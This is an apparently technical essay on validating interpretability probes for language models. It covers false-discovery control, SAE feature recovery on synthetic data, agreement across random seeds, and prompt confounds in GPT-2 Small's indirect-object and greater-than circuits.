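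Outperforming a model with random weights is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Unlike a random model, a trained model may contain heads that track how many names a sentence has, and those heads could separate the prompts without doing the task. The paper lists closer comparisons, including resetting a single block of the network and using a partly trained version of the model. A version saved just before the model learned the task would be especially useful because it already handles ordinary text but can't yet do the task.

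### False discoveries and knockoffs

Keeping the highest score guards against even one false head. That is stricter than necessary for someone who wants a list of 40 candidates and can live with a few mistakes. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false entries in such a list:

FDR = average of (false selections / all selections),

where an empty list counts as zero. At an FDR of 10%, a method that usually selects 40 heads should include about four false ones at most.

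The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher gets a p-value for each head from its own shuffles, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × 0.1 / 144. The first k heads make up the list. For a list of 26 heads, the 26th p-value has to be 0.018 or less.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries another approach, called knockoffs. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. A classifier then gets the originals and the copies together, and each feature j receives the statistic

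Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|.

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The method selects every feature with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than features. The method selected 129 of them, with t = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

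The 10% guarantee holds only if swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), but SAE features don't follow one, so the 10% is better read as a target than as a proven bound. The feature with the third-highest W, for example, was active on 5% of the sentences and exactly zero on the rest, whereas a Gaussian copy is practically never zero. A classifier could therefore rely more on one than the other for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

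His conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow either. The method measures what a feature adds to all the others. If two features both mark praise, neither adds much to the other, and the classifier may give both small weights. Useless features also get a negative W about half the time, and the method relies on this, so a strongly negative W doesn't show that a feature is actively misleading, as he claims. He measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the sentences it was trained on, in a single run.

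For a discrete-code probe, shuffling the labels and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction is better than using a test that assumes a normal distribution. Each code is either present or absent, so its values are far from normally distributed, and shuffling requires no assumption about their distribution.

### Cheaper rivals

A probe that beats all these nulls may still be unnecessary if a simpler method works about as well. O'Neill and Bui's simple baseline, which takes the raw difference between a head's two average outputs, roughly matched the probe on GPT-2 Small (an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85) once the baseline had about 500 examples.

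There is a statistical reason why it needed so many. Even if a head doesn't respond to the behaviour at all, its two averages will differ a little by chance. If its outputs have a total variance of σ² and the prompts are independent, the expected squared length of the difference is

σ² × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative prompts. With five of each, the typical length is 0.63σ, so the ranking largely reflects how variable each head is. With 250 of each it drops to 0.09σ, and real differences can stand out.

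If a paper gives both methods the same labelled prompts and repeats the comparison on several random samples, readers can see whether the codes add anything.

Another alternative uses the model's own neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward layers, so it needs no dictionary. SAEs became popular largely because researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task that goes from a city to its state to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded single steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the output by adjusting them.

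A researcher who extends the ten-prompt probe from attention heads to feed-forward layers should first try using the index of the most active neuron as the code. This code doesn't require fitting a dictionary, so if it separates the prompts as well as the dictionary codes do, its success can't be due to an overfitted dictionary.

### Why rejecting every null isn't enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what a researcher can conclude once a test has rejected all the nulls. Its first example is a test that fails to reject them. The test checks whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future, which a model that maps every state to zero does perfectly. This empty model passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A dictionary that gave every activation the same code would likewise pass a test of whether codes stay the same in new prompts.

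The study then examines a test that looks sound. The researchers trained SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and used separate data to train the SAEs, interpret their features and test the interpretations. They linked each feature to the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the link if the word was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all 16 nulls, four per layer: a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy imitation of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active.

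They next took the 150 most strongly linked features at each layer and checked whether the model used them for the word in question. They removed a feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, both where the linked word came next (ΔL_C) and elsewhere (ΔL_other). A feature passed if ΔL_C was positive and

(ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error > 1.96.

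As a control, they removed other features that were active about as often and as strongly but had links to different words.

Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable control. Removing the feature had the predicted effect for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of the controls. A strong link is therefore evidence about what a feature does. But although the first test had rejected every null, more than half of the features that passed it failed the removal test.

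Some of those failures may reflect a flaw in the second test. To check, the researchers removed directions computed from the gradient of the linked word's score, which should affect that word by construction. In the smaller model the test detected 90% of these directions, so a lack of sensitivity can't easily explain why only 40% of the features there passed. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so the check couldn't validate the test. The researchers also did the reverse and switched features on where they were normally inactive. This supported 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests, so a feature that fails one intervention may still matter to the model.

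The nulls were also rather easy to reject. Even the noisy imitation, which should have been the hardest to reject, kept little of the original feature's link to its word. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* acknowledges that its authors chose the nulls and that rejecting these doesn't guarantee rejecting other nulls.

The study checks each test on cases that should pass, which is also easy to do for a discrete-code probe. The researcher copies the code table, picks a head outside the accepted circuit, and gives it an unused code on 50 of the 250 positive prompts. A code that common would have less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing only on positive prompts by luck. Yet it adds at most one to the head's count of positive-only codes, so the head hardly moves in O'Neill and Bui's ranking. A score based on label separation would rise by 20 percentage points.

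## Testing recovery against known features, new random seeds and more data

Planting a code in the code table tests the read-out. A researcher can test the dictionary similarly by planting features in artificial activations, fitting a dictionary to those activations and checking whether it recovers the planted directions.

### Artificial activations with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. For each sample, they switched each feature on or off at random, gave each active feature a random positive strength, and summed the active features. On average, 20 features were active per sample. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries, matching the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

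They scored an SAE's recovery of a feature as the highest cosine similarity between that feature and any dictionary entry. A high score is unlikely to arise by chance, because in 100 dimensions the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature.

In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. In the other, some were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers find in language models.

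| SAE design | How it limits active entries | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number for every input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average over a batch of inputs | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries of increasing size | Almost none | 7–9% |

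When features had unequal frequencies, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four SAE designs, including TopK. The features that the SAEs recovered were nearly all among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. A dictionary can therefore miss more than 90% of features and still cover most occurrences.

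This failure isn't overfitting. With equal frequencies, TopK found nearly every direction, so the data was sufficient to find them, and the other designs settled on different directions that also reconstructed the data reasonably well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit makes training less likely to find such alternatives. With unequal frequencies, they blame the objective, because an SAE reduces its error much more by learning a common feature than a rare one. A shortage of data may contribute for the very rarest features, which are active in about three of every million samples, but it doesn't explain why TopK found about five times as many features as the others.

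The SAE in the ten-prompt probe uses a sparsity penalty, a different design from all four. A researcher could test it with little compute by creating 144 artificial heads with known directions, adding one extra feature to 26 of them on the five positive prompts only, and fitting 200 entries to the resulting 1,440 vectors. If no entry points along the extra feature, or the read-out doesn't rank those 26 heads near the top, there is little reason to trust the same settings on GPT-2 Small.

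### When a wrong dictionary reconstructs better

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the right number of active entries, known as L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that if L0 is too low, a dictionary of true features gives a worse reconstruction than one that mixes them.

For example, suppose two features are at right angles and have strength 1. Both are on in 30% of inputs, each is on alone in 10%, and neither is on in the remaining 50%. The SAE can use only one dictionary entry at a time. If its two entries are the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are on, so its average squared error is 0.30. If the second entry is instead the diagonal between the two features, the SAE can reconstruct both together perfectly, and it still has an exact entry for the first feature alone. Only the second feature alone causes a squared error, of 0.5,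 so the average falls to 0.05.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were on in an average sample. They trained an SAE that could use only five entries at a time, and compared it with the true dictionary under the same limit. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88. They had trained the SAE on 15 million samples of this simple artificial data, so memorisation is not a plausible explanation for its lower error.

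They also prove that below the right L0, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, because some small change towards mixing always reduces it. In a smaller experiment with an average of two active features, they started an SAE at the correct answer but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The entries picked up positive amounts of features that tended to occur with their own and negative amounts of features that tended not to.

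Setting L0 too high also produces mixed entries, but many entries remain correct. Setting it too low mixes every entry, and the damage is hard to undo. SAEs that started with L0 at 20 and came down to the correct 11 during training learned the true features, while SAEs that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong entries at the end.

For a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 that gives the lowest average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary entries, because entries that contain some of the same features point in more similar directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data, and its minimum on Gemma-2-2B coincided with the best sparse-probing results. The calculation is trivial for the ten-prompt probe, whose 200 entries form 19,900 pairs. But the result is only a rough guide for a penalty-based SAE fitted to ten prompts,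 because the evidence comes from BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with plenty of data.

The finding is a particular concern for vector quantisation because the decoder receives exactly one codebook vector. If an activation contains several features, that vector has to represent the combination. A code from a vector-quantised autoencoder is therefore better read as a common combination of features than as a single feature.

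### Fitting the dictionary twice

Without a true list of features for GPT-2 Small, the best available substitute is to see whether separate fits agree. The basic test compares two dictionaries, A and B:

1. Fit A and B to the same activations from different random starting values. Remove any entry that is never active on held-out prompts.
2. Scale every entry to length one, and compute the cosine between each entry of A and each entry of B.
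3. Pair the entries one to one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly.
4. Count the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7.
5. Shuffle the partners at random and count again.

Comparing every pair of entries from two dictionaries of 200 takes only 40,000 cosines. The dictionaries need different starting values, because otherwise an entry that hardly moves during training would match its own copy in the other dictionary.

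One-to-one matching prevents a single broad entry in B from being matched to many entries in A. This restriction may make little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed entries to share a match, and when they checked the result with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978.

Shuffling the partners shows how similar the entries are in general. If most of the heads' outputs point in similar directions, even unrelated entries will have high cosines. But shuffled partners are a weak baseline because they aren't chosen as the best matches. A harder comparison finds the best matches between A and a dictionary fitted to random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as the real activations but no other structure.

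### Similar directions with different effects

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran both of these controls, on SAEs for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study asks whether matched features are interchangeable. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, let the later layers run, and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. He then did the same with the feature's partner from another seed to get δ′, and computed

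error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

with both sums running over held-out images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For instance, a partner that changes the output in the same direction but half as much just passes.

In the three settings Li tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. With shuffled partners, none of 4,608 pairs did. In two of the settings, Li also fitted SAEs to random vectors with the right covariance, and one pair out of 5,120 passed. Matched pairs therefore pass far more often than chance, but many are not interchangeable. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had a cosine above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active. Of these, 208 failed.

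A formula in the study helps explain why. Measured at the edited layer, before the later layers run, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and r is the size of the partner's coefficients relative to the original's. For given c and ρ, the lowest possible value is 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. To reach 0.25, c times ρ must be at least 0.87.

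The usual threshold of 0.7 thus identifies entries that are clearly related, but is too low to show that one can replace the other. Li's limit of 0.25 is also a choice, and the pass rates come from vision models, so they may be quite different for GPT-2 Small. The formula follows from geometry, so it applies to any SAE of this kind. It also predicted the outcome of the full test with at most 34 mistakes among the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

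### Matching integer codes

Two fits of a discrete-code probe agree if they group the prompts the same way, even if they number the codes differently. To check this, the researcher runs the same prompts through both fits and counts how often each code from one fit occurs with each code from the other. The table below shows invented counts for one head on 20 prompts.

| | Fit B: code 57 | Fit B: code 4 | Fit B: code 130 | Total |
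|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A: code 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Fit A: code 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Fit A: code 11 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |

The fits never agree when their code numbers are compared directly. The Hungarian algorithm, applied to these counts, pairs code 2 with 57, 7 with 130, and 11 with 4. With these pairings, the fits agree on 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 20 prompts, or 80%.

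If the two fits were unrelated but used their codes as often as they do here, they would agree under the same pairing on (8×9 + 7×7 + 5×4) / 20² = 35% of prompts on average. The true chance level is higher, because the algorithm picks the best pairing after seeing the counts. To measure it, the researcher shuffles the prompts in fit B, pairs the codes again, and repeats this many times.

The shuffle is essential for heads with very common or very rare codes. If a head produces one code on 95% of prompts in both fits, the fits will agree on at least 90% of prompts. If both fits instead give every prompt its own code, the algorithm can pair the codes perfectly, so agreement is 100% for the real data and for every shuffle. The heads that O'Neill and Bui rank highest are closer to this second case, because they have many codes that each appear on few prompts.

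In a stricter version, the researcher chooses the pairing on one set of prompts, freezes it, and measures agreement on another. All the heads in the ten-prompt probe share one dictionary, so a single pairing should work for all of them. The researcher should then translate the positive-only codes selected in fit A into fit B's numbering and test whether they still separate new positive prompts from new negative ones. This test is needed because high overall agreement could come entirely from common codes that the read-out ignores.

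Another useful check is whether matching by direction and matching by use give an entry the same partner. If they don't, the entry and its partner by direction may point the same way but be selected on different prompts, or the entry and its partner by use may be selected on the same prompts because they respond to different features that happen to occur together.

### Why an entry may not come back

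To follow up the differences between seeds that Paulo and Belrose had found, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They counted how often each entry of one SAE reappeared in the other 95, using the 0.7 threshold.

About 52% of entries came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable entries were active less often, and their automatic descriptions tended to mention surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries. Removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries.

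More training reduced the instability at first, but about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions to show how different fits could divide the same region of activation space differently. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but they recovered entries in the plane only about 25% of the time. They recovered the plane itself far more reliably.

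When entries don't match individually, a researcher can compare the regions they span. The researcher finds the r main directions among fit A's unmatched entries, then measures how much of fit B's unmatched entries lies within those directions. For unrelated random vectors of 768 numbers, the expected share is r/768, so ten directions would capture only about 1.3%. If they capture 60%, the two fits are probably describing the same part of the model's activity in different ways. A probe can still use that region, but naming individual codes in it isn't justified.

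Agreement between fits doesn't prove recovery, because a design that always mixes the same correlated features will give the same wrong entries every time. On GPT-2, about 3–5% of JumpReLU SAEs' entries were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK SAEs at the main setting. Yet JumpReLU recovered far fewer of the planted features than TopK in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The most stable design in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison was the traditional SAE with a sparsity penalty, the kind that O'Neill and Bui use. Under 1% of its entries were unstable, but it explained less variance than TopK SAEs with about as many active entries.

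With only ten prompts there is a further trap. If a dictionary stores its training examples, a new seed will probably store the same examples, and the entries will match very well. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the fit on new prompts as well:

| New seed, same ten prompts | New seed, ten new prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry returns | Entry returns | It describes something common to prompts of this kind |
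| Entry returns | Entry doesn't return | It depends on the particular prompts |
| Entry doesn't return | Entry doesn't return | The data don't determine this direction, so compare regions |

An entry that returns in both cases may still only record a head's typical output on this template. The relevant figure for the probe's claim about a behaviour is how often the entries behind the selected positive-only codes return. An average over all 200 entries could hide the fact that these are the least stable.

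The test does detect one failure that automatic interpretation misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### What more data changes

Ghosh and colleagues applied a strict version of the matching test to SAEs trained on different amounts of data. They matched decoder and encoder directions separately. They counted an entry as a match only if both pairings gave it the same partner in the reference SAE (trained on 500 million tokens) and both cosines were above 0.7.

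| Language model | SAE design | Strict matches, 5 million tokens | Strict matches, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sparsity penalty | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sparsity penalty | 19% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | Sparsity penalty | 24% | 32% |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the reconstruction was no better than a vector of zeros. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the score was already 0.98 or higher at five million tokens and rose by only 0.005 to 0.007 after that. Most of the entries took far more data to settle, so this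 score alone is a poor guide to when to stop collecting data.

The match rate depends heavily on the threshold. On Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens matched the reference on 73% of entries at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5, and 18% at 0.7. The looser matches can be poor. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one entry's automatic description was about medical words, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

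Two details make the percentages harder to interpret. The paper prints three example pairs, and in two of them both entries have the same index (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 entries, that is very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random values. If they did, SAEs trained from different seeds would probably match less often. The paper also reports the same number of training steps for every amount of data, but says that each activation was used once, in batches of the same size. These can't both be true, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

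The ten-prompt probe uses far less data. It has about seven vectors per entry, while five million tokens provide 76 per entry even for the study's largest dictionary, which has 65,536 entries. The probe may need far less data, because ten similar sentences contain far fewer features than five million tokens of web text. But O'Neill and Bui don't report match rates across seeds or across draws of ten prompts, so there is no positive evidence that the probe's entries would reappear.

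A larger sample directly helps with only one of the four conditions in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, the one about average loss. It can't guarantee identifiability, the condition that all the best solutions contain the same features. Without identifiability, every seed may find a good solution and the solutions will still differ, as with the features that share a plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data.

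### The case for narrow data

If an SAE has too few entries for everything in general text, training it on a narrower kind of text might help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) make this case, arguing that broad training data makes an SAE use its entries for common, generic patterns. They cite earlier work in which the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

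O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma-2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than SAEs of the same dictionary sizes from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text. Automatic and human evaluations linked entries in the medical SAEs to specific clinical ideas, such as infectious mononucleosis.

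This fits well with the artificial data, where SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. A feature for a particular disease is rare in general text but much more common in medical questions, so an SAE trained on medical questions is more likely to learn it. The same reasoning supports fitting a probe's dictionary to prompts for one task. But training on medical text should improve reconstruction of medical text anyway, and explained variance is weak evidence of recovery. Matching the medical SAEs across seeds would test more directly whether they contain more of the model's features.

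The argument for narrow data also does not support using very little of it. The medical dataset has about 50 million tokens, roughly 35,000 times the number of vectors in the ten-prompt probe, and its questions cover many diseases, symptoms and treatments.

That variety matters because an SAE can separate two features only if they sometimes occur apart. Suppose every positive prompt contains features f₁ and f₂ at the same strength, and no negative prompt contains either. The two features then appear in the activations only as the sum f₁ + f₂, and the sparsest way to represent it is a single entry for both. The SAE would learn this entry again with every seed and every new set of names. Only prompts that contain one feature without the other could show which of the two the behaviour depends on.

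## Checking what else differs between positive and negative prompts

O'Neill and Bui's positive and negative indirect-object prompts always differ in two ways at once. The positive prompts, such as the one where Elon gives the model to Sam, use one name twice and have an obvious next word. When a third person, Andrej, gives it instead, every name appears once and there is no obvious next word. A code that only detects a repeated name would therefore pass every held-out test, repeat fit and comparison with shuffled labels. It would also pass with a new template if the negative prompts still introduced a third name.

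Detecting the repeated name is also one of the model's own steps. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identified the accepted circuit, which it describes as finding all the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. At the second "Elon", duplicate token heads and induction heads signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads then stop the name mover heads from attending to "Elon", and the name movers copy "Sam" to the output.

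A head can belong in the circuit even if its codes indicate only that a name occurs twice. A researcher would be right to list that head, and the AUC measures only whether the list is accurate. But it would be wrong to say that the head's codes mark the indirect-object task, because the head probably does the same thing in any sentence that repeats a name.

### A two-by-two set of prompts

To separate the two readings, the researcher needs prompts in which the repeat and the call for an indirect object vary independently. Here all four begin "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting" and continue as follows:

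| | The sentence calls for a recipient | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A name occurs twice** | … Elon gave the model to | … Elon put the model on |
| **No name occurs twice** | … Andrej gave the model to | … Andrej put the model on |

Both of the original prompts are in the left-hand column. The published comparison therefore varies the repeat but never varies whether the sentence needs a recipient. The right-hand column is where the hypotheses come apart:

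| What the code tracks | Repeat, "gave … to" | Repeat, "put … on" | No repeat, "gave … to" | No repeat, "put … on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated name | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| A call for a recipient | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| The two together | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Real codes won't be this clean, so the researcher can compute the interaction. If p is the share of prompts in a cell that have the code, then

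I = (p for repeat, "gave" − p for repeat, "put") − (p for no repeat, "gave" − p for no repeat, "put").

A code for the two together gives I = 1, and either of the simpler codes gives I = 0. With 100 prompts per cell, the standard error of I is at most 0.10. Many of the codes in this probe are rare, so it is better to freeze a head's whole set of selected codes and define p as the share of prompts with at least one of them. The dictionary's fitting set should include all four kinds of sentence. Otherwise a code may be missing from the "put" prompts only because the fitting set had no such sentences.

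The table leaves one alternative explanation, a code for "exactly two names". Every prompt without a repeat has three names, so this code would give the same pattern as a code for a repeat. Two more sentences can distinguish the two codes. "When Elon, Sam and Andrej finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" has three names and a repeat. "When Elon and others finished their meeting, Sam gave the model to" has two names and no repeat, but Elon is still a clear candidate for the next word. A code that marks a clear recipient, however the model identifies one, should therefore appear on the sentence with "others" too.

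The prompts also need to match in name order and, because the probe averages over tokens, in length. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between GPT-2 Small's circuits for sentences that open "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. If one name order is more common in one set of prompts, a code for name order could look like a code for the task.

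### Sorting the prompts by whether the model succeeds

The label "positive" describes the prompt, but researchers who use it in a probe assume that the model does the task on that prompt. They can check this by running the model on every positive prompt and comparing the codes that appear when it succeeds with those that appear when it fails. A code that only reflects the prompt's wording should be about equally common in both groups.

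The number of failures in a set of prompts depends heavily on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the giver's name, which it did on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. At that rate, 250 positive prompts contain about two failures, and collecting fifty takes about 7,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring the first word the model writes to be the right name. GPT-2 Small met this standard on 79.7% of their 300 prompts, which left 61 failures to study.

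They then searched 24,576 SAE features for ones that were more active on the failures. The strongest was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. Its automatic label mentioned cryptographic keys, but the feature responded to the word "keys". The prompts used eight different objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature did not restore the correct answers. In four further runs with freshly generated prompts, the model still failed on most of the "keys" prompts, but a different feature ranked first.

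The failures likely occur because "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". The strict scoring would count that as a failure even if the model still preferred the right name to the wrong one. This is a guess, but comparing the probabilities of the two names on those 45 prompts would test it.

Sorting prompts by success can introduce its own confound. Comparing successes and failures that share an object, a template and a name order addresses this but uses up data quickly. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the keys prompts, the number of features that differed significantly fell from 146 to 5, partly because only 19 failures remained.

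When the model rarely fails, a graded measure of its performance uses more of the data than a pass/fail split. The researcher can test, within the positive prompts alone, whether a code becomes more common as the model's preference for the right answer grows. The greater-than task suits this test well. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) measured the total probability on valid end years minus the total on invalid ones. This difference averaged 81.7% with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points, so the prompts differ enough to compare.

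### Do close negatives switch the circuit off?

The same check applies to the negative prompts, on which the model is supposed not to do the task. O'Neill and Bui came closest to testing this when they compared five kinds of negative prompt for the greater-than task. A positive prompt for this task reads "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 15". Their usual negative prompt, which ends in "14" instead, gave the best AUC. Prompts with "1501" as the start year did worse, and unrelated sentences ("I've got a lovely bunch of", followed by a noun) did considerably worse.

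O'Neill and Bui explain this by saying that good negatives are close to the positives but don't activate the circuit. An end date in the past makes the sentence nonsense, so the circuit probably stays inactive. A start year of "01" keeps the circuit active because the model still has to find a number above 01.

The result for unrelated sentences supports only the advice to keep negative prompts close to the positive ones. Nearly every head, whether or not it is in the circuit, will produce different outputs for a sentence about a competition and an unrelated sentence. Positive-only codes then appear in nearly every head, so they no longer identify the circuit.

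It is less clear that the usual negatives turn off the greater-than computation, because O'Neill and Bui infer this from the AUC. A direct test would measure whether GPT-2 Small still prefers numbers above 23 after "1523 to the year 14". The preference might well persist, since nothing forces a language model to drop it when the end year comes before the start year.

The indirect-object confound appears here too, and it offers a simpler explanation for the good AUC. The positive prompt contains "15" twice and the negative one doesn't. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit's attention heads attend to the start year and pass it on, while feed-forward layers make the comparison. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that two of those heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9), are also in the indirect-object circuit,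 where Wang and colleagues class them as induction heads. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, so at the second "15" it attends to the "23" that came after the first. If the prompt ends in "14", there is no earlier copy to match.

On this account, the usual negatives do disable some of the circuit's heads, but they do so because the century doesn't repeat, not because the date is impossible. Prompts that end in a *later* century would tell the two explanations apart. For example, "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 16" makes sense but doesn't repeat the century. If these prompts give as high an AUC as the usual negatives, the missing repeat is responsible. If the AUC drops to the level of the "01" prompts, O'Neill and Bui's explanation looks better.

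"Off" is too strong for the indirect-object negatives. Wang and colleagues used the average activation over three-name sentences as a neutral replacement, intending it to preserve information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name. Name movers presumably still move names on such sentences, but not one particular name.

O'Neill and Bui recognise that close negatives hide any head that does the same job in both groups. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, previous token heads copy information about the first "Elon" to the following word, and the two versions of the prompt are identical at that point. O'Neill and Bui added random web text to the SAE's training data, hoping to make such shared heads visible, but this change lowered the AUC on indirect objects.

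As they describe it, though, the added text changed the dictionary but not the comparison between positive and negative codes. Using unrelated text as a third group in the read-out would be more informative. Heads that distinguish the close negatives from unrelated text, but not from the positives, perform computation that both kinds of prompt require.

This also casts doubt on a result that O'Neill and Bui count in the method's favour, which is that the probe finds head 2.2, a previous token head. By their own reasoning, that head does the same job in the circuit on positive and negative prompts, so its high score probably comes from something else, such as the varied words it copies later in the sentence.

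### The century and the year

The poor result for the "01" prompts is surprising if the codes follow the start year. The positive prompts have up to 97 different start years and these negatives have only one, so a head that passes on the year should produce many codes that appear only on positive prompts. One explanation is that the codes hardly encode the year.

O'Neill and Bui's separate greater-than SAE gives some support for that. Its activations followed the century far more closely than the year. They plotted its coefficients in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. The points formed two clusters, one running roughly from low years to high ones and the other with no visible order by year. Some individual heads followed the year more closely, so information about the year was not entirely lost.

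O'Neill and Bui do not establish why the century dominates, but the prompts may explain it. The century occurs twice in each prompt and the year once, and the probe averages over all the tokens. The SAE's loss then favors features that capture whatever varies most, whether or not the model's answer depends on it.

With the usual negatives, this could produce codes that look meaningful but aren't. The start centuries run from 12 to 18. If both groups draw on that range and every negative prompt ends one century earlier, then "18" comes last in about 36 of the 250 positive prompts and in none of the negative ones. A code for "ends in 18" is therefore positive-only by construction, and will remain so on another thousand prompts generated the same way.

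The researcher can prevent this by pairing each start century with a different one from the same seven, so that every century comes last equally often in both groups. Some negatives will then end in an earlier century and some in a later one, which also gives the researcher prompts for testing the missing repeat.

### What agreement with a known circuit is worth

The usual reply to these worries is that the probe's heads match published circuits that other people found. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, argues that people identified those circuits without using the new method's score, so a method that recovers them has captured the real mechanism.

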